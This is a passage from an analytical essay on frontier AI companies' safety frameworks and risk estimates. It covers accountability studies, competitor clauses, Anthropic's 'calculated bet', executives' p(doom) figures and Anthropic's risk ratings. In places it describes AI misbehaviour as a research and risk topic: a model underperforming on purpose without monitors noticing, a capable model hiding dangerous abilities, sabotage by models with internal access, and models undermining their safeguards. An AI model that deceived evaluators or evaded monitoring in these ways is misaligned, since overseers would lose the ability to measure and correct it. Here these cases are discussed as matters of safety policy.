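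The percentages depend on a demanding standard. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study. The researchers had to use their own judgement in scoring. They assessed what companies had promised in writing, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Written promises are still the right thing to examine for accountability, because outsiders can rarely see anything else.

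For *What is Safety?*, a paper presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three major generative AI companies. They used critical discourse analysis, which involves close reading for how language establishes authority and power. They found that the documents spread responsibility widely among companies, users and governments and left it unclear who was accountable. The companies presented risk as broad and urgent, and offered continuous monitoring, testing and gradual release as the response.

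This kind of study depends heavily on interpretation, and De and colleagues start from the view that safety is political as well as technical. They also include everyday harms from chatbots, so their findings are not specific to catastrophe. OpenAI's framework is a partial exception to the pattern they describe, because it makes the chief executive responsible for accepting residual risk. But being responsible for a decision does not mean having to answer for it, and only the board can overrule the chief executive.

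### The argument that frameworks imply too much confidence

Collman and colleagues think that building superintelligence at the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster, but their argument about the frameworks does not depend on that belief.

1. A failed bridge can kill only so many people, but nobody knows how bad the worst outcome of frontier AI would be or what might cause it.
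2. Any list of foreseen dangers will therefore probably leave some out.
3. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, and a capable model might hide one.
4. Safeguards can fail. Protections against misuse have tended to collapse within days or minutes of a model's release.
5. A company can manage such a risk responsibly only if it estimates the total, including dangers it may have missed, and stops when the total is too high.
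6. None of the five frameworks they examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, has a process for making that estimate.

They conclude that companies going ahead under these frameworks assume, but have not shown, that whatever they left out is small enough to ignore.

Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield. People crossing one need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting others, and have some way of not stepping on those they still can't detect. The researchers found that most frameworks attempted the first task, some touched on the second, and the third was largely missing.

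The middle premises have held up well. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that a model can do badly on purpose without its monitors noticing, at least when told to. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety test, in a part of the company's work that its monitoring did not fully cover. The premise about safeguards may now be too sweeping, because refusals have improved greatly. Still, Astra's 91.5% leaves room for failure.

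The fifth premise is the most open to dispute, because any estimate of unknown dangers must be partly a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but say that even an estimate of "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated" would be useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different action from a 2% or 0.2% chance. At present, a company could publish the same framework whichever of these estimates it believed.

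Collman and colleagues' explanation for the missing numbers is more speculative. They suspect that an honest estimate would scare off investors and lead policymakers to question whether the companies should exist. That incentive is real, but it doesn't establish why a particular company left the numbers out. They concede that they can only guess how much of the omission is due to honest mistakes, habit and motivated reasoning.

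### Whether companies can manage the risk without numbers

The case for the frameworks starts with how immature the science is. In its first framework, published in 2023, OpenAI wrote that research on catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be". In 2026 the company still estimated risk only "where appropriate and practicable", using tiers that describe what a model could do. Nobody can check a 3% chance of catastrophe the way staff can check whether a model breaks into a test system. A doubtful figure can also last a long time once people start repeating it, as Compton's supposed three in a million did.

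A conditional promise can also work without a probability. OpenAI restricted its own research, at what it called great cost, after finding only that it could not rule out a Critical model. This is probably the best evidence that thresholds are useful, although the Hugging Face accident also gave OpenAI a reason to slow down.

Aviation also offers some support, since the FAA does not ask for a probability for escape slides. But it does set requirements, which a manufacturer cannot waive by deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

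Immature science is a better excuse for the gaps in risk analysis than for those in governance. In the Stelling study, even a company that borrowed every best practice would score only 39% on analysing risk, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. Governance measures such as appointing an internal auditor don't require a scientific breakthrough, and the same company would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%.

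The developers' case is therefore stronger on when to add safeguards than on when safeguards are good enough. Observing a model's abilities can settle when to add them, but judging whether they are good enough involves comparing the remaining danger with some limit. A company that gives no limit is asking people to trust its judgement. Collman and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies would share their estimates in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who had the power to stop dangerous work. This would reduce the risk of the public treating a rough guess as fact.

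### What OpenAI changed after the criticism

Collman and colleagues critiqued OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced days later. The 2025 version meets several of their objections. OpenAI now says that tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities. If a model may be hiding an ability, OpenAI proposes either finding a better test or assuming a cautious upper bound. It has also stopped simply repeating ability tests on a model with safeguards, a practice it calls "flawed", and now assesses each safeguard instead. OpenAI also removed an exception that let it continue "safety-enhancing" development of Critical models.

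AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better but underspecified. It said the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework was not much of a commitment.

OpenAI also dropped its earlier pledge not to release a model above "medium" risk, which Fortune (2025) reported, and the new version has no "medium" level. OpenAI explained that the "low" and "medium" ratings had played no part in how it operated the framework. The practical effect may be smaller than it seems, because the old rating applied after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good protection could still have qualified for release. Even so, outsiders could compare a release with the written definition of "medium", and "sufficiently minimize" has no such definition.

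OpenAI now fully tracks a danger only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the relevant ability, criteria it partly credits to Meta's framework. Collman and colleagues had already criticised a similar rule at Meta because failing to find a path to disaster doesn't show that none exists. OpenAI does keep a separate list of less well understood dangers for research, including models that replicate themselves or undermine their safeguards.

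The dangers covered in these documents can change from one version to the next. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In its 2026 document for regulators, OpenAI included a related category, harmful manipulation, and described its approach as exploratory.

OpenAI has begun to add independent oversight. In November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company started a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors can find problems that OpenAI's staff miss or play down. But under the 2025 framework, the chief executive still decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

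## The argument that building dangerous AI is a justified bet

Anthropic builds AI models even though it fears AI could cause a catastrophe, and Claude's constitution describes this as a "calculated bet". Askell and colleagues acknowledge there that the company "occupies a peculiar position" but deny that it is contradicting itself. They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This argument addresses why a company would build such models at all, whereas a safety framework can help it decide whether to release them.

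Anthropic also makes commercial success part of the bet. It argues that this success lets it do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. That may well be true, but the same argument can justify almost any profitable decision.

### Earlier versions of the bet

The constitution refers readers to *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023. The essay argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers would need access to such systems. At the time, Anthropic was wary of speeding up the field. It generally did not publish research that would advance AI capabilities, and in 2022 it had used the first version of Claude for safety research rather than release it. By February 2026, Anthropic described its strategy as staying at the frontier with systems "among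 the world's most capable".

OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affects society. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

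Musk made a similar case for xAI in July 2023. He said he would pause work on superintelligent AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. By 2023, three companies had joined the AI race on the grounds that someone more responsible should be in it. Their entry added competition, but it is hard to tell whether it made frontier AI development safer.

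### Whether powerful AI is coming regardless

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk.
3. The developer's presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel that reduction.
4. Therefore, it is better for a careful developer to take part than to abstain.

Askell and colleagues introduce the premise about inevitability with an "if". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), is more certain, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

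One objection is that the people who call powerful AI inevitable are among those making it happen. Investors and lawmakers who believe them have less reason to try anything else. In the same essay, Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and the idea that powerful AI is inevitable could be self-fulfilling too.

Defenders of the bet reply that one company cannot stop the others by leaving. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies would carry on. This is probably right, and no further claim is needed to compare taking part with abstaining.

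But even if powerful AI will come, it doesn't follow that nobody can affect how fast it comes. Anthropic believes the pace can be changed, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. A developer can therefore take part in the race while pressing for rules that would slow everyone down. If it is racing only because its rivals won't stop, it should strongly support those rules.

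### Whether a careful developer lowers the risk

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it thinks its presence helps because it can develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for rivals to copy and lawmakers to require. It says it can also tell the world what its models can do, and put extra effort into beneficial uses such as medical research. Anthropic thinks much of this depends on being a competitive frontier company, since otherwise it would "simply be theorizing" about how to make safety practices work.

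Anthropic has some evidence for its argument. Eleven other companies published safety frameworks after it did, and it supported SB 53, which became law in California. It also says that other developers now widely use its methods for assessing and improving models' behaviour. Some of its examples are weaker, such as a 70–75% discount for nonprofits, which is generous but has little to do with catastrophe.

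However, whether a company is careful depends on how it behaves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. These filters, which detect and block dangerous requests, are among the protections Anthropic promises to maintain. Competition makes lapses more likely, because a developer that has to keep up with careless rivals has less time to be careful.

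In Anthropic's defence, it disclosed the lapse itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found some of the company's disclosures alarming but had a moderately better opinion of it after reading them. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and wouldn't have expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

The premise also requires only that Anthropic be more careful than whoever would take its place. That is a low standard, since Anthropic's framework was the best in the study by Stelling and colleagues and earned only about a third of the possible score. If Anthropic left the frontier, some of its safety researchers would presumably join rivals and make them more careful. The benefit of Anthropic's presence is what remains after subtracting that gain.

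### Whether its presence speeds up the race

Askell and colleagues leave the premise about speed unstated, but Anthropic discusses it in the February risk report. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, although its terms forbid this. They can also learn from leaks, or work out its methods by studying its models. More generally, Anthropic's success shows investors that AI makes money, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more. The company admits that it may be helping other developers build equally risky systems without equal safeguards.

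These effects grow as Anthropic succeeds. The company counts its commercial success as part of how it makes AI safer, but that success also draws more money into the race. Its stock-market listing, for example, must have strengthened the case for investing in its competitors.

Anthropic replies that faster progress might lower some risks. It could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. With faster progress, developers might also build very advanced AI using methods like today's, which Anthropic thinks are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. And they might build it before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress is even more sudden. But faster progress would also leave less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, to improve safeguards, and to pass laws. Anthropic concludes that it "isn't obvious" whether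 acceleration raises or lowers risk overall.

Anthropic says it cannot tell whether acceleration is harmful. This is a fair summary of the uncertainty, but it weakens the argument, because the bet is justified only if the benefit of having a careful developer outweighs any harm from acceleration.

### The people who never agreed

Even if all three premises are true, some people would reject the conclusion. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. If only the consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do.

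AI developers also expose billions of people to a danger those people never accepted. A developer could reply that the public never accepted the greater danger from its rivals either. If people have to face one of the two, they would presumably prefer the smaller.

This reply resembles the case for operating on an unconscious patient, who cannot be asked for consent but would probably give it. But most of the people at risk from AI can be asked, and they have governments that can act for them. The company making the argument also decides that there is no better option, estimates the odds and earns the revenue.

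Anthropic accepts part of this point in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It says the best way to put its safety recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. If those third parties answered to the public, their oversight would come closer to consent than anything a company could do alone.

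### A worked case

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful developer stays out of the race. If it joins, its safety work cuts the risk by 10%, but its presence speeds up the race, which raises the risk by 5%. The chance of catastrophe is then 20% × 0.90 × 1.05, or 18.9%, so the developer has made the world slightly safer by joining.

| Cut from safety work | Rise from acceleration | Total risk |
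|---|---|---|
| Developer stays out | Developer stays out | 20.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 15% | 20.7% |

With a 15% rise, the developer has made things worse. The break-even point is a rise of about 11%, because 1 ÷ 0.90 is about 1.11. In general, if safety work cuts the risk by a fraction *r*, acceleration cancels the benefit once it raises the risk by *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). If safety work cuts the risk by only 2%, a rise of about 2% cancels the benefit.

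The 20% does not affect the break-even point. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could agree on whether a developer should join, if they agreed on the effects of its safety work and of acceleration.

Nobody has measured either effect, which would require comparing the world with one in which the developer never existed. Someone who thought that rises of 5% and 15% were equally likely would expect the total risk to fall from 20% to 19.8%. A small error in the estimate for safety work would eliminate that reduction.

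In this case, the argument might justify one company's decision to join the race, but it cannot show that the race itself is acceptable. If catastrophe means extinction, cutting the risk from 20% to 18.9% saves about 90 million lives on average, which is an excellent reason to join. But the remaining 18.9% is still an enormous risk.

The argument is also easy to copy. Suppose five developers each join to reduce the risk, believing they are in the 5% row, but all of them are in the 15% row. Each then multiplies the risk by 0.90 × 1.15, or 1.035. If their effects simply compound, the total risk rises from 20% to about 23.8%.

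### Absolute and marginal risk

In the 5% row, the developer's marginal risk is negative because joining the race lowers the total risk by 1.1 percentage points. The absolute risk, meaning the total, is 18.9%. A company would join if it looked only at its marginal risk, but not if it refused to work on anything with a total risk above 1%.

Anthropic's risk reports use "absolute" risk in a narrower sense, to mean the risk if every developer were like Anthropic. If some rivals are more careless, the actual risk is higher. The company also discusses acceleration separately from its marginal rating. The absolute and marginal ratings could therefore both be low even if the actual danger were high and Anthropic were adding to it by speeding up its rivals.

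### How the bet entered Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy set a limit on absolute risk. According to Williams and Freund, the company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

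Later versions of the policy gave Anthropic more room for judgement, according to the policy's changelog. In October 2024 it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its current security standard had to stop.

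Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change, and some are convincing. Testing methods go out of date quickly, for example, and teams that had to test every three months had less time to improve their tests. The company also added protections, including a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. But as the rules became less specific, outsiders had fewer ways to tell whether it had broken them.

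The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its old policy had limited the absolute risk from its models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now considered this a mistake. It argued that if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

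Anthropic's policy now reflects this calculated bet by separating what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

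Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it might also pause in situations the policy doesn't list. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research, which determines when a model counts as "highly capable". Its promises to delay development apply only to such models. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

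Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding test. If developers normally increase the effective scale of their training ninefold in a year, they would have to increase it about 81-fold. Anthropic also says the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress by as much. It wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, when AI progress speeds up further progress. That makes sense for a warning about self-improvement, but a model could be very dangerous in other ways before the promises to delay apply.

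### Competitor clauses

Anthropic's earlier policies took some account of rivals, despite its description of them in version 3.0. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy had a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company change its safeguards because of what rivals do. It covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened the clause in 2024.

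OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some protections have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

| Policy | When it applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless rival causes an extreme emergency | Loosen its restrictions | AI must help in the defence |
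| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | It must press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Not adopt some protections itself | It applies to protections that depend on wide adoption |
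| Anthropic, 2026 | By default | Follow its own plans instead of the industry-wide recommendations | It must delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals have strong safety measures and its own are weaker |

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the 2026 version, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

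OpenAI's conditions may be less strict than they look, even with the promise to announce any change, because its test is about marginal risk. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so the test becomes easier to pass as the world becomes more dangerous. Other developers could then relax their own requirements because OpenAI had relaxed its. Meta's rule about models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe could have a similar effect, because a danger that rivals' models already pose is no longer unique.

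Comparisons with rivals can also make companies safer. Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better at a similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to make the same promise. But developers know little about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply.

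### Karnofsky's defence and the charge of broken promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic could have been forced to pause if its staff found that a model had crossed a high threshold, so they were under pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions. He also considers some of the old goals unachievable. Williams and Freund report him saying that the highest security standards are not currently possible.

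Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would alert the world. For a long time, a developer can be in a position where it can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused during such a period would look alarmist, and its rivals would overtake it.

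This is a good argument against an automatic pause, but a weaker one against a limit on risk. If developers can spend years unable to tell whether their models are dangerous, that is also a reason for caution.

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Some say its employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people relied on this when choosing where to work. The organisers of a November 2026 public statement against Anthropic also cited the change. Karnofsky replies that the company always had the right to revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

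The critics have the stronger case in this dispute. Anthropic's old policy had a competitor clause, but Anthropic rewrote the policy before the situation covered by the clause had arisen. Anthropic also later wrote that the old policy applied "without regard" to what other developers did, so people could reasonably have understood it as a promise to act alone. Whether the new policy is safer is a separate question, and breaking a promise can sometimes be the right decision.

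Williams and Freund at first viewed the change somewhat negatively but grew more positive as they studied it. They think the collective action problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic could fall behind if it kept its promise to pause, and keeping the promise but using the competitor clause would give it an incentive to play down how much risk it was adding. They therefore prefer that Anthropic openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks.

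They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. They also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is. How hard a company pushes may be the best test of whether it believes its own argument, because binding rules for everyone would remove its main reason for going ahead.

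### The societal cost-benefit test

Under the new policy, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. In February 2026, it concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It rated the risks from its own systems as low, and called acceleration a meaningful caveat that was "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze". It weighed these against the good it could do by staying at the frontier.

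Anthropic applied a cost-benefit test but gave no overall figure for either the costs or the benefits. The benefit it relied on was "keeping our company in position" to carry out "potentially beneficial activities", though it said it doesn't want to preserve that position at all costs. Still, the company chose what to count, weighed it and announced the result on behalf of a society that took no part in the decision.

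Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more concrete examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. Security specialists have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These are real benefits, but a rival's model might have provided many of them too. In February Anthropic rightly limited its test to benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. Those additional benefits are much harder to demonstrate.

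The estimate of the risks was also open to question. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February finding about automated research. METR criticised the sample size of the company's survey of how people used the model, and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

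Anthropic had written in February that its discussion of benefits might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. By August it had raised its risk rating for misalignment to "low" and was seeing signs that its models were getting better at automated research. Axios reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model, called Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best existing one. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Holding back Model 2 limits what outsiders can do with it but does little to reduce the risks of building such models.

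In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The policy sets extra requirements for Anthropic if it concludes that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and still goes ahead, partly because its marginal risk is lower. Anthropic says it would then have to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve the risk report if marginal risk played a major role in the decision. Anthropic decides for itself whether the risk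 is high, so it still has a reason to prefer a low rating, though a weaker one than when a high rating could have forced it to pause.

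## Percentages from executives and "very low" in risk reports

Anthropic rates catastrophic risk in words, such as "low", but several people who run or advise AI companies have given percentages, usually when asked for their p(doom). A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term is loose, so two people can give the same figure while worrying about different events.

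The table lists what five of the best-known figures have said themselves, leaving out numbers that other people attribute to them.

| Person | Date | Estimate and event | Period | Conditions | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | On stage at an Axios event |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | About 10–20% that AI ends humanity | None given | None given | On stage at the Abundance Summit |
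| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | No number, but "definitely non-zero" | None given | None given | Lex Fridman's podcast |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | No number; the bad case is "lights out for all of us" | None given | Describes the bad case only | Interview with StrictlyVC |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% that AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given | His own post on X |

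Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is the only one of the five who gives a number, a specific event and a time period. His 10% estimate is the one compared earlier with Britain's safety limits. He gave it in reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation post and was not resigning himself. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as adding that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

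### A very bad outcome need not be extinction

Amodei said he hated the term p(doom), according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Besides his 25%, he gave a 75% chance of things going "really, really well", which leaves no chance of a mediocre future. He was probably contrasting two directions rather than giving a careful forecast.

Going really badly would certainly include extinction, and might include a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI or an engineered pandemic that most people survive. In a 2023 podcast interview with Logan Bartlett, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, including catastrophes that result from people misusing AI or nations fighting over it.

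Converting Amodei's 25% into a chance of extinction within ten years, the event Hubinger estimated, requires two more estimates that Amodei did not give. If a fifth of the very bad outcomes are extinctions and half of those would happen within ten years, the chance is 25% × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If four-fifths are extinctions and nine-tenths of those would happen within ten years, it is 18%. Amodei could therefore be much more optimistic or more pessimistic than Hubinger about extinction, even though 25% sounds worse than "more than 10%".

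Some forecasts are also conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". He said most people could then die, as Axios reported. Someone could agree with this forecast and still have a low p(doom) if they expected developers to improve alignment first or not to build superintelligence at all.

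Amodei, Musk and Hubinger attached no such condition. Their estimates presumably allow for whatever governments and companies, including the speaker's own, end up doing. This makes an executive's p(doom) odd, because Amodei, for example, can change how carefully Anthropic behaves, which an outsider can only guess.

Musk's March 2024 statement is a clear case of the gamble framing because he also said the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. In July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, he thought AI would most likely turn out well. But he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't because, he said, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

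### Leaders who give no number

Hassabis said on Fridman's podcast that he has no p(doom) number because it would imply a precision that doesn't exist, but he called the risk probably non-negligible. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Fridman in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic and expected humanity to rise to the challenge. Verbal descriptions like this are imprecise, since a high underlying risk and an optimistic forecast are compatible with almost any number.

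Altman's public tone has changed more than once. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". That May he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025 he was presenting the dangers as manageable. His June essay *The Gentle Singularity* was largely about how smoothly people were adapting to AI, though he still wrote that the safety problems needed solving. In September 2026 he acknowledged that AI could escape human control and argued for pacing its development, as Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*.

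Altman may have changed his mind about the odds, or he may have been discussing different outcomes with different audiences. It's hard to tell which, because he never gave a number. Coxon suspects the second explanation is common. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

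Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. He sounded more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. He gave no probability either time.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, still dismisses the danger. He called the worries "made up" while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, so Huang has a financial interest in the matter. That doesn't make him wrong, and the executives who give high estimates have interests of their own.

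### Anthropic's four ratings

In February 2026 Anthropic rated four dangers, looking mainly at Claude Opus 4.6, which was then its most capable model.

| Danger | What it involves | Rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible | No sign of consistent dangerous goals; internal monitoring |
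| Automated research | AI speeds up technical fields so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps AI with dangerous goals do harm | Very low | The model is far from fully automating research |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain such weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters, checks on users, and a search for ways around the filters |
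| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model cannot yet help groups that are already well resourced |

None of these ratings comes with a probability or a time period, but Anthropic describes what would make the risk of sabotage higher or lower. It would consider serious harm "very unlikely" if models could not do complex technical work reliably and people always reviewed the models' actions, and "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic already used Opus 4.6 heavily, sometimes without a human operator, so the model was somewhere between these two cases.

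The one number in the discussion of sabotage concerns severity. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more in relative terms. A 50% rise would add one percentage point to a starting likelihood of 2%, but 12.5 points to a starting likelihood of 25%. The ratings don't include a starting likelihood, so readers can't tell how much harm Anthropic has in mind.

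The wording has changed several times since February. In April Anthropic rated the risk from its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was a big jump in ability, equal to several ordinary releases by Mowshowitz's estimate, but the label was still "very low". That label evidently covers a wide enough range for the risk to rise within it, and readers can't tell how close the risk came to the top of that range.

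On 25 June Anthropic corrected the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which had called the alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. The error was minor, but seven weeks later Anthropic deliberately changed its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and most of the news coverage led with that change.

Other changes in the August report got less attention. Anthropic raised its risk rating for automated research from "very low" in February to "low". A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that the assessment for known chemical and biological weapons had worsened too, though Anthropic rated no danger above "low". The blogger also noticed that Anthropic was less confident in its automated research rating, because models had begun to reach the top of its best tests, which can then no longer measure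 how much better a new model is.

A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, kept both ratings at "low". Anthropic said the model was still well below its human researchers and engineers, and that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. It attributed the misalignment rating to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise a risk rating. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, then realises there is a one-in-ten chance that its reasoning is wrong and the real figure is 5%. Its overall estimate should rise to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, almost six times as high. The estimate rises because 0.1% is so close to zero that an error could raise the figure far more than lower it. The same reasoning applies to a company that has never seriously asked whether its method might be wrong, but its rating would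 look better because it leaves out this uncertainty.

### The evidence behind the ratings

In August Anthropic presented its argument about misalignment more formally. It defined risk as the expected harm remaining after safeguards. It considered misalignment it knew about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it multiplied the probability of the problem by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop.

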